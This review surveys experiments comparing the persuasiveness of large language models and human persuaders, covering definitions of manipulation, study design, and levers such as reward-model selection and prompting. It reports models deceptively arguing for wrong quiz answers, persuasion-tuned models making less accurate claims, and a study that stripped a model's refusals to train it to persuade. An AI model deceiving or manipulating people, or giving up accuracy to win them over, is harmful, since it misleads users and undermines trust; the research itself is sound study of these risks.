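# AI and human persuasion, and whether language alone can exploit the mind

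## What is compared and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion occurs when text or speech produced by an artificial intelligence system changes people's beliefs, attitudes or actions. Most of the research concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Psychologists, political scientists and the companies that build these models have run experiments to measure how much people's views change when a model argues for something such as a tax, a vaccine or a charity.

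The first question is whether AI systems change minds more than skilled human speakers do when both use ordinary language. The second is whether special forms of language, such as hypnotic phrasing or trigger words, can influence listeners without giving them reasons.

Whether AI systems are more persuasive than people is a separate question from whether language can persuade through special routes. An AI system could beat every human speaker by doing more of what human speakers already do, such as bringing more facts, meeting more objections and replying immediately at any hour. Its success would therefore not be evidence for special routes. A hypnotic phrase might also turn out to work, even if an AI system were no better at using it than a stage hypnotist.

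### Persuasion, manipulation and special mechanisms

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, by the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2024), defines persuasion as influence that works through a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person can in principle resist. A friend who argues for taking the train to a wedding, and shows the timetable and fares, is persuading. The paper defines manipulation as covert persuasion that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. A seller who invents a rival buyer to hurry a customer is manipulating the customer, who still makes the decision but bases it on false information.

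El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" for both honest argument and manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses it only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. The broader sense suits the experiments better, because a rating scale measures how far a person moved, not how fair the persuasion was. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) examine manipulation but call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because the change they record may come from honest arguments, manipulative ones or both. They counted manipulative moves separately and found that a higher count did not consistently go with more success.

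Rational persuasion and manipulation are also hard to separate in a real conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Selective use of true facts is hard to classify too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which leaves them endorsing their new belief. Other writers test for influence that bypasses rational thought, and *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) shows where that test fails. It correctly counts guilt-tripping someone into a donation as manipulation, but it misses charm and peer pressure, which need not bypass rational thought. It also wrongly counts testimony, since someone can take a pharmacist's word on a dose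 without reasoning about the dose and without being manipulated.

A special mechanism here means a supposed way for wording to change belief or behaviour without working through reasons, information, trust or ordinary emotion. Suppose a car dealer is told on a sales course that a command hidden inside a harmless sentence will make customers sign without knowing why. A test would compare that sentence with one that has the same facts but no hidden command, spoken by the same dealer in the same friendly tone. If only the version with the command sold cars, the difference would need an explanation. The extreme form of such a claim is neurolinguistic hacking, the idea that suitable words can control a brain as code controls a computer, which is better known from fiction than from laboratory research.

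Most manipulation needs no special mechanism. The invented rival buyer, for example, works through false information and the ordinary fear of missing out. El-Sayed and colleagues borrow from bioethics the category of "reason-bypassing" manipulation, which operates outside a person's awareness. This is closest to what the dealer hopes for, but defining the category is not evidence that words alone can manipulate people this way.

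These definitions leave open whether persuasion has to be deliberate. For AI systems, *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) counts any process by which a system alters its users' beliefs, deliberate or not. Its example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though nobody at Google had intended this. Nearly all the experiments below concern deliberate persuasion, in which researchers instruct a system to argue for a given position.

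### Three meanings of superpersuasion

On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in a post that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). The post does not define "superhuman", and Fox News observed at the time that Altman did not elaborate on the outcomes. In an October 2025 interview for Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he explained why he worried more about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover.

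"Superhuman persuasion", or superpersuasion, can mean three things:

- persuasion beyond average people, which an AI system achieves if it moves persuadees further than an ordinary person does;
- persuasion beyond the best people, which requires it to outdo those with the most talent, training and practice;
- persuasion without limit, the power to talk anyone into anything.

These claims need different evidence. A contest against ordinary volunteers only shows how a system compares with average people. To show that a system beats the best human persuaders, researchers must find very good ones, give them time to prepare and give them an incentive to try. An average shift of 10 or 15 points on a 100-point scale does not support the claim that persuasion is unlimited, even if it is much larger than the shift a human achieves, because it means that everyone moved a little or that many people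 hardly moved at all.

The term "superpersuasive" is often used loosely. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes DeepDebater, a program for competitive policy debate, and claims only "a high level of proficiency" in that activity in its conclusion. Simon has the unlimited sense in mind when he describes the most apocalyptic scenarios, in which people cannot resist persuasive machines. He doubts these scenarios, mainly because a persuader must first get someone's attention, and because views are hard to change even then.

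### The standard experiment

Most of the later evidence comes from studies that share a simple design. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which set AI systems against champion debaters and professional canvassers, followed these steps.

1. Each persuadee rates agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The statements concerned British policy, and the researchers averaged three questions on each.
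2. Software assigns the persuadee at random to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control group. Because chance does the sorting, people who enjoy arguing with chatbots do not pile up in one group.
3. The two parties converse by typed message, here for two to ten exchanges and a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell persuadees whether a person or a program was typing.
4. The persuadee rates the same statement again.
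5. The researchers compare the change in each group with the change in the control group.

The control group matters because ratings drift. People who answer a question twice give slightly different answers, and someone who happened to give an extreme answer the first time tends to give a milder one the second. An active control holds a conversation of the same kind on a neutral topic, so that the drift, and whatever chatting does by itself, appears there as well. Subtraction then removes it:

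*persuasive effect = (after − before, persuaded group) − (after − before, control group)*

The figures in this example are invented.

| Group | Before | After | Shift | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuader | 40 | 54 | 14 | 13 pp |
| Human persuader | 40 | 49 | 9 | 8 pp |
| Active control | 40 | 41 | 1 | – |

The AI advantage is 13 − 8 = 5 percentage points (pp). Leaving out the control group and subtracting 9 from 14 also gives 5. The control group is therefore needed to tell whether either persuader had an effect, but not to compare the two. An effect of 13 pp is an average, so it does not mean that 13 people in 100 changed sides. Everyone could have moved 13 points, or a quarter of the group could have moved 52 points while the rest did not move.

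The choice of control can substantially change the headline result. Akbulut and colleagues tested 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India on public policy, finance and health. Their control group read information cards that favoured one side, so the study measured what a conversation with the AI system adds to one-sided reading. If such cards moved readers in the invented example from 40 to 46, the AI effect would fall from 13 to 8 pp and the human effect from 8 to 3 pp. The gap would still be 5 pp, but the AI system would go from 1.6 to 2.7 times as persuasive as the human, even though the conversations were the same. Readers therefore have reason to be suspicious of claims that AI is "so many times as persuasive" until they know what the control group did.

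In practice researchers fit a statistical model instead of subtracting four averages. Hackenburg and colleagues predict each final rating from the initial rating, the issue, the group and the number of conversations the persuadee has already had. The model must also allow for differences between individual persuaders and persuadees, because one debater's many conversations are not independent tests of debaters in general.

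Bias from politeness is harder to remove. A persuadee who has just heard someone argue for a policy may rate it a few points higher to be agreeable. A control group that chatted about something neutral doesn't correct for this, because its members heard no argument to be agreeable about. This bias probably matters less when comparing AI and human persuaders, as long as persuadees are about equally polite to both.

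### Opponents and outcomes

The AI advantage depends on the human used for comparison as much as on the AI. In many studies that human is a crowd worker, someone who does short paid tasks through a website and may never have tried to change a stranger's mind. In the invented example, where the AI managed 13 pp, its advantage would be 9 pp over a crowd worker who managed 4 pp, but only 3 pp over a trained debater who managed 10 pp.

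There is also no single obvious kind of expert. Competitive debaters can marshal evidence quickly, but they usually argue aloud and in front of judges. Professional canvassers and fundraisers have practised on members of the public, often thousands of them, but in person, where their face and voice help. Both groups lose some of their advantage in a typed conversation. Pay and preparation also matter, because an expert who is unprepared or has no reason to try won't show how persuasive experts can be.

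Persuasion can change attitudes, intentions or actions, and a study of one does not establish the others. A smoker may agree that he should stop and resolve to stop in January, yet still be smoking in February. Akbulut and colleagues measured all three in turn: a belief on the 0 to 100 scale, a commitment in principle, and a commitment of money. In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let persuadees give away any part of a £1 bonus, which measures real behaviour, though with little money at stake. They also cite earlier work in which the effects of AI persuasion on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so a conversation that raises ratings may not be effective at getting people to give money.

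### How far people move one another

Effects of 8 or 13 pp are hard to interpret without knowing how much human persuasion usually achieves, which political scientists have measured carefully. The usual reference on presidential advertising is *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020). It reports 59 experiments, run during the 2016 American campaign, that tested 49 professionally made advertisements on 34,000 people. Some respondents watched a campaign advertisement and others watched one for car insurance, then all answered a short survey. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of the candidate it promoted or attacked by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, a little over 1 per cent of the scale's range. It moved intended votes by 0.7 pp, too little to distinguish from chance.

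A small average effect could hide large effects on particular audiences, so the researchers compared Democrats, Republicans and independents, closely fought and safe states, and attacks and praise. They found little variation. The *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects eight figures in the paper, none of which alters a conclusion, and gives the largest positive estimate in any week as 0.43 of a scale point. The experiments measured the effect of one more advertisement in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands, not the effect of the whole campaign. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found a small effect on actual votes in a field experiment with online advertisements, which estimated the change in the Democratic share of the vote precinct by precinct.

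Conversation can sometimes do much more. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied 56 canvassers in Miami who visited voters unannounced and talked with them for about ten minutes about transgender people. The canvassers asked voters to explain their views, recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and consider whether that experience helped them understand the lives of transgender people. A comparison group had a doorstep conversation about recycling, which served the same purpose as an active control. Of the voters on the list, 501 came to the door and entered the follow-up, which consisted of online surveys that seemed unrelated to the visit.

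Canvassed voters' warmth towards transgender people rose by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a group. For comparison, Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The difference between the canvassed voters and the comparison group remained three months later. Support for a law against discrimination showed no effect until the survey explained the word "transgender". Support was then 0.36 points higher among the canvassed voters, on a scale from −3 to +3. An attack advertisement later lowered support in both groups but did not close the gap.

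The result mattered more because *Science* had recently retracted a study of canvassing by LaCour and Green, done with the same Los Angeles organisation. Still, Broockman and Kalla tested a whole conversation and say they cannot be certain which part of it produced the effect. Many voters had also perhaps never had to form a view on the subject, unlike the choice between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton.

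The effect of human persuasion therefore ranges from almost nothing for one more advertisement to about 10 points for a good conversation on a favourable subject. An AI system that moves people 10 points in a quarter of an hour is far more persuasive than the advertisement, but not obviously more persuasive than the volunteers who went door to door in Miami, whose effect lasted for months. The scales and topics differ too much to compare the figures directly. A fair comparison would test a person and an AI system on the same issue, using the same scale and participants from the same pool.

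## Early contests between AI systems and human persuaders

IBM built Project Debater to debate people aloud. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim et al., 2021) describes its separate components, which searched newspaper articles for claims and evidence, arranged them into a speech, and looked for replies to the opponent's points. In a public debate in San Francisco in February 2019, the system argued for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, an experienced competitive debater. The audience voted before and after the debate, and Natarajan won over more of them. Slonim and colleagues concluded that people still prevailed in debate, although machines had already beaten champions at chess and Go.

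Project Debater faced experts, but in most experiments over the next few years, the human opponents were ordinary people and the task was often just to write a short message.

### Averages over old models and mixed tasks

*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023), a meta-analysis that pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants, found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and human communicators. The AI systems were worse than humans at changing what people intended to do, but about as good at changing perceptions, attitudes and actual behaviour.

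"AI" meant many things in those experiments. CityU, Huang's university in Hong Kong, lists chatbots, smart speakers, robot journalists, virtual influencers, recommendation systems and AI doctors. Few of these are meant to change anyone's mind on a disputed question. Responses to them may also depend on what people think of machines. If two groups read the same news story, credited to a robot journalist for one group and to a person for the other, any difference in their responses reflects their trust in robots rather than how well robots write. The paper appeared online in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT, so it can contain little evidence about models of that kind.

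*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), a later meta-analysis that covers only large language models, found seven studies that compared a model directly with people. They included 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. The pooled difference was 0.02 in the models' favour in Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers are spread. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, the difference would be half a point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.2 points in favour of people to 2.3 points in favour of the models.

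That result averages very different contests, so it is not a precise finding of no difference. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the variation in the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single written message that the reader could not reply to. Some researchers measured changes of opinion, while others counted how often people took advice in a quiz or asked readers how effective a message seemed. If GPT-3 lost to people by 5 points in writing and a later model beat them by 5 points in conversation, the average would be zero, even though each contest had a clear winner.

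Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate these influences statistically. After they controlled for model and topic, the models did much better against human persuaders in conversations than in single messages. But the same analysis implausibly put GPT-3 ahead of GPT-4. With only 12 results and five explanatory terms, it could easily fit chance patterns in the data, as the researchers warn. They stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the newest model they included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A single good experiment on a recent model is better evidence about current systems than their average.

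### Written messages by lay people and consultants

Persuasion research takes so long to publish that a recent paper may describe an old model. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues published *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* in 2025, but their first experiment used messages that GPT-3 wrote in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They asked it for 50 messages of about 200 words in favour of banning smoking in public places. Participants read one of these, a message written by a person, a GPT-3 message that a person had selected, or a message on an unrelated subject.

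The researchers then tested GPT-3.5 and messages about other policies, including a ban on assault weapons and a carbon tax. According to a summary of *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, the models' messages typically moved support by 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as the human messages. Lay people wrote the human messages, so the experiments show that these early models could match ordinary writers, but not how they would have compared with professionals.

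Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, recruited eight American political consultants to write 18 messages of under 200 words, three for each side of three issues: vaccine mandates, the deportation of illegal immigrants, and whether American elections are rigged. GPT-4 wrote messages of about the same length. In late 2023 the researchers showed messages from one of these sources to Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats, while a control group read nothing. In all, 4,955 people took part.

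GPT-4's messages moved readers 3.0 percentage points further than the consultants' when they argued for a statement, and 2.4 points further when they argued against one. Nearly all of this advantage came from right-leaning messages. GPT-4 was ahead by 6.3 points when arguing against vaccine mandates and by 4.1 points when arguing that elections are rigged. For left-leaning messages, the gap was at most 1.5 points on each issue and never distinguishable from chance.

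All eight consultants were Democrats, which may explain the pattern. Their right-leaning messages were as long as their left-leaning ones, so they do not seem to have put less effort into them. But they may have been worse at defending views they rejected, and Republican consultants might have done better. The researchers add that consultants rarely write in this format and often work in teams over weeks or months. GPT-4 matched the consultants when they argued for their own side, but in a format that probably did not suit them. The comparison also included only 18 texts by consultants.

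The researchers mainly wanted to know whether GPT-4 would be more persuasive if it adopted the language and beliefs of the reader's own party. Overall, it was not. Readers were also poor at telling who had written the messages. A quarter of those who saw only the consultants' messages thought an AI language model was the most likely author.

### Conversations with lay people

Salvi and colleagues had people debate an opponent live, because a written message cannot answer an objection. They released a first version in 2024 as *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final one, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in 2025. The 900 participants debated either another participant or GPT-4 online. In half of the debates, the opponent, whether human or GPT-4, received personal details about the participant, such as age,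 gender and political affiliation. This made four kinds of debate, with 150 of each. The human opponents were volunteers with no particular skill at persuasion and no reward for succeeding.

In the best-known result, GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than a human opponent 64 per cent of the time, excluding ties, in which the two were equally persuasive. Ties are common because participants gave their opinions on a five-point scale. If, hypothetically, 40 of every 100 comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in about 38 and the human in about 22. The 64 per cent figure does not measure how many people GPT-4 persuaded or how much further it moved their opinions.

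The 64 per cent figure restates a result about odds. Two equally good persuaders have odds of 1 to 1. GPT-4 with personal details had odds about 81 per cent higher, or 1.81 to 1, which is the same as 64 wins in every 100 contests that are not tied. The estimate is rather uncertain. The first version of the study gives a range of 26 to 161 per cent for the improvement in odds, which corresponds to between 56 and 72 wins in 100.

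Without personal details, GPT-4's odds were only 21 per cent better than a human's, or about 55 wins in 100, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. People who received personal details did no better than people without them. The famous figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with personal details to people who had none. A clear result with the details and an unclear one without them do not establish that the details made GPT-4 more persuasive. Larger experiments on tailoring, described below, test this more directly.

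Salvi's human debaters had little reason to try hard, but Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid their human persuaders for success in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. The revised paper has a new first author and a more cautious title, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). It describes an online quiz for 1,242 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers.

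Each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions about trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Some quiz takers worked alone. The others chatted with either a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. For each question, the software assigned the persuader an answer to argue for and did not show the quiz taker the assignment. The assigned answer was correct about half the time.

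| Quiz takers | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone (no persuader) | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Compared with quiz takers who worked alone, human persuaders raised the share of correct answers by 7.8 percentage points when they were truthful and lowered it by the same amount when they were deceptive. Claude raised it by 12.2 points and lowered it by 15.1, the latter almost twice the human effect. Deception could change more answers than truthful advice because most people who worked alone already knew the right answer. Liu and colleagues' main measure is how often quiz takers chose the answer that the persuader argued for, which was 67.5 per cent of the time with Claude and 59.9 per cent with a human. Unlike the comparison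 with people who worked alone, this measure includes those who would have chosen that answer anyway.

In a follow-up experiment, a second model, the Chinese DeepSeek v3, beat human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues didn't recruit new human persuaders for this experiment. They compared DeepSeek with those from the first, on the types of question that the two quizzes shared, which gives weaker evidence than a randomised contest would.

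Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about a point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders did not become less persuasive. The decline occurred when Claude argued for wrong answers, and quiz takers seem to have learned from spotting them. Once they had rejected one of its wrong answers with high confidence, they followed its later advice 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. Rejecting a human persuader's wrong answer made no such difference. This decline would not have appeared in a contest with one short conversation per person, which might therefore overstate how well a deceptive AI system does with someone who can check its answers.

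#### Whether conviction explains Claude's lead

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude did better because it sounded more certain. They counted words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "definitely", which linguists call maximisers. Claude used more of them than the human persuaders did, and quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used them often. Claude also used fewer hedges such as "maybe", but hedging had no detectable connection with success.

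The evidence for this explanation is weak. In the fullest version of the analysis, maximisers account for about 1.4 points of Claude's lead of roughly 8 points. Message length accounts for almost 5 points, although that estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14. Fourteen words leave room for an answer and perhaps one reason, so Claude may have won partly by giving more reasons.

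The word counts also ignore context, so "I'm not absolutely sure" would count as conviction. Because nobody assigned confident wording at random, maximisers may just accompany something else that persuades. DeepSeek used them even more often than Claude but was less persuasive. Liu and colleagues are cautious about this explanation, which has since been retested, as described below.

### Experienced debaters and a campaign video

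Volunteers who want a bonus are better opponents than those who don't, but they are still lay people. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model that Meta released in 2024, in 100 written debates against 20 experienced human debaters, the kind of opponent that had beaten Project Debater. Each debate had six turns, and five judges, who did not know which side was the machine, chose a winner and scored both sides.

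Llama won 51.2 per cent of the time and had the sixth-best average score of the 21 debaters. Each of the 20 experienced human debaters faced it only about five times in the 100 debates, so the exact ranking is not very reliable. Raters generally gave the model higher marks than its opponents for clarity, confidence and formality, but it had no general advantage in convincingness, evidence or originality.

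Winning over judges, who know they must pick a winner, is different from persuading the other person in a conversation. Belluzzo and colleagues also asked raters for their own opinions before and after the debate. These tended to move towards whichever side the rater thought had won, whether Llama or a human. The result is a large advance on Project Debater, but the model was already old when the paper appeared, and it roughly matched experienced debaters rather than beating them.

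Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested newer models against a different opponent, a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate. In August 2025 they asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Some participants watched the video, which argued in favour. Others discussed the question with one of four chatbots, and a control group watched a non-political video.

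The chatbots raised the share of supporters by an average of 20.3 percentage points over the control group, and the video raised it by 13.5. Chen and colleagues report these effects as 0.203 and 0.135 "scale points", but they had reduced the five-point answers to support or no support, so the figures are differences in the share of supporters. All four chatbots did better than the video, with effects ranging from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.

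A short video is at a disadvantage against a conversation. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words, while a person speaking at an ordinary pace says perhaps 150 in a minute. Viewers also had no chance to say what worried them about the policy, or to get a reply if they thought it was unfair to taxpayers. A human advocate typing in the same chat window might also have beaten the video. Because the experiment changed both the persuader and the format, it does not show how much of the 6.8-point gap came from the persuader being a machine.

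The comparison is still useful to a campaign manager. Campaigns already pay for short videos and cannot afford a skilled human persuader for every voter, so a chatbot would replace the videos. In an earlier study, Chen and Kalla found no significant difference between an older Claude model and campaign advertisements, so the newer result is some evidence that the models have become more persuasive.

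This result rests on a single issue, however. The researchers had planned the same contest on raising the American minimum wage, but a survey fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video. They instead estimated the video's effect from their previous study, adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. On that basis, the chatbots had an effect of 13.6 points and the video 5.9. In November 2025 they ran another experiment with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but without a human opponent.

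## How training, prompting and tailoring change an AI system's persuasiveness

The AI systems in these contests differed in size, training and instructions, so the results cannot show what makes one system more persuasive than another. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied this directly in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. They had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with people in Britain. Across three experiments, they varied the models' size, training and instructions, and how much the models knew about the person they were trying to persuade.

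The paper's total of 76,977 participants counts people once for each experiment they joined, and 42,357 different people took part. Participants could leave a conversation after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved readers' views by 6.9 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved people's views by 3.6 points more than the message did. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed about 40 per cent of the original effect.

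| Lever | What the researchers compared | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Models whose training took ten times as much computation, and smaller ones | 1.6 pp |
| Developer's post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 and GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 pp |
| Post-training for persuasion, open models | Llama models with and without a reward model | 2.3 pp |
| Post-training for persuasion, commercial models | GPT and Grok models with and without a reward model | 0.6 pp |
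| Prompting | An instruction to use facts, and a bare instruction to persuade | 2.3 pp |
| Tailoring | Models with and without details about the persuadee | 0.4 pp |

In their summary, the researchers report that post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent and prompting by up to 27 per cent. These relative figures sound much larger than the changes in percentage points (pp) because the original effect was small. The 27 per cent is a rise of 2.26 pp, from 8.34 pp with the bare instruction to 10.60 pp with the instruction to use facts. The 51 per cent for post-training is a maximum. Adding a reward model raised the effect of the open models from 7.3 to about 9.6 pp, or 32 per cent, and that of the commercial models from 9.8 to about 10.4 pp, or 6 per cent.

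### Model size

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the adjustable values that it learns in training. Hackenburg and colleagues instead ranked models by the amount of computation that went into their initial training, which grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. They compared 17 models without any special training in persuasion, the largest of which took more than 10,000 times as much computation as the smallest. Each tenfold increase went with about the same number of extra points:

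*extra effect = 1.59 pp × log₁₀(increase in computation)*

A model with 100 times the computation of today's largest would therefore add about 3.2 percentage points to the current persuasive effect of 10.6 points. This projection goes beyond the data and relies on outside estimates of the size of commercial models, which their developers do not publish.

The best evidence that larger models are more persuasive comes from the open models, because the researchers gave them all the same training in conversation. Each tenfold increase in their size added 1.83 percentage points to the persuasive effect. Size made no reliable difference among the commercial models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), which were probably much larger.

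A later version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version by 3.5 percentage points in a direct comparison. That is more than the projected gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training, but they could not see what OpenAI had changed. A developer can therefore make a model much more persuasive without making it larger, and perhaps without intending to.

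### Post-training for persuasion

The researchers also trained models to persuade, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other method adds a reward model, a separate program that predicts how persuasive a reply will be.

1. The researchers took 56,283 earlier conversations for which they had the persuadee's ratings before and after.
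2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict the outcome of a conversation from the part that had already taken place.
3. In a new conversation, the persuader model writes at least 12 candidate replies at each turn.
4. The reward model scores every candidate, and the software sends the one with the highest score. The persuadee never sees the others.

Suppose the person being persuaded fears that a carbon tax will hurt pensioners. One candidate reply describes a rebate for people on low incomes, another tells a story about a flood, and a third repeats the case for cutting emissions. If the reward model predicts final ratings of 58, 54 and 51 for these replies, respectively, the software sends the one about the rebate.

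Using a reward model to choose the most persuasive of several candidate replies doesn't change the persuader model, so the gain depends on how much the candidates differ. If their effects follow a bell curve, the best of 12 will be on average about 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 20 about 1.9. If all 12 replies are nearly the same, even a perfect reward model would add almost nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the reward model helped commercial models so little because developers had already trained those models to answer consistently.

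Imitation added only 0.26 percentage points, which could be chance. The reward model made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with little money could therefore build a model about as persuasive as a leading commercial model from the year before, without the developer's safeguards. The method could probably do better, because the reward model only chose among replies written under the same instruction.

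A smaller experiment had the opposite result. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) gave 835 Americans short texts on ten divisive questions, such as whether to keep the penny. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B already modified to remove most of its tendency to refuse requests. It still refused to write more persuasively, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. Further training on persuasive arguments then increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Training on pairs of better and worse arguments added almost nothing. Like a reward model, this method uses data on what persuades people.

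This evidence is weaker than the levers study's. The comparison was with a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites, so the training in argument may partly have undone the effects of that training. GPT-4's texts also did no better than a neutral text, although GPT-4 had persuaded readers in other experiments, including the one with political consultants. The two studies may not conflict, because imitating good arguments probably helps a model that argues badly more than one that already argues well.

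### Instructions and the use of facts

Changing a model's instructions is much easier than training it. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned one of eight instructions at random to each conversation. The simplest only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Six others each described a strategy:

- information, which means giving many facts and much evidence;
- storytelling, which relies on personal experiences and narrative;
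- norms, which means showing that other people, especially similar ones, agree;
- moral reframing, which connects the position to the persuadee's own moral values;
- deep canvassing, which means drawing out the persuadee's views before arguing;
- debate, which uses rhetorical devices from the British Parliament.

The last instruction described all of these strategies and let the model choose. Information worked best, with an effect 2.29 percentage points larger than the simplest instruction's. The next best instruction gained 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than giving the model no strategy.

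The failure of deep canvassing is surprising, because the volunteers in Miami used it with effects that lasted for months. But they spoke face to face and could tell voters about times when others had judged them. A language model has no such experiences, and people may find its sympathy unconvincing. Asking questions also uses up turns in a nine-minute conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues say their results apply only to these strategies as carried out by language models.

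When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. This figure does not isolate the effect of a single claim, because an instruction to use facts may also change the tone or length of the replies.

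Lin, Czarnek and colleagues also tested the importance of facts by taking them away, in a study of voters that *Nature* published in December 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The chatbots were instructed to be positive, respectful and factual, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

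The American chatbots moved people by "a couple of percentage points", David Rand, a senior author, says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. He says this is still substantially more than one would expect from campaign advertising. People who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved more than those who already agreed with the chatbot. The largest shift came in a separate experiment with 500 people on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. This would fit with people being easier to persuade on subjects they have thought about less.

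Chatbots that did not back up their arguments with evidence were less persuasive, and discussing policy worked better than discussing a candidate's personality. Withholding facts is a stronger test than counting them because the researchers control whether the facts are there. But a chatbot that may not cite evidence can seem evasive when a voter asks for some, which may explain part of the drop in persuasiveness. Still, in both the British and American results, factual claims account for much of the effect on political attitudes, and neither set of results shows an important role for special wording.

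### Accuracy

People can rarely check 25 claims during a short conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings of a sample of claims agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Of all the claims, 81 per cent scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

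The most persuasive instruction, which was to use facts, made the most persuasive models less accurate. Under this instruction, 62 per cent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the open models by about 2 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older version.

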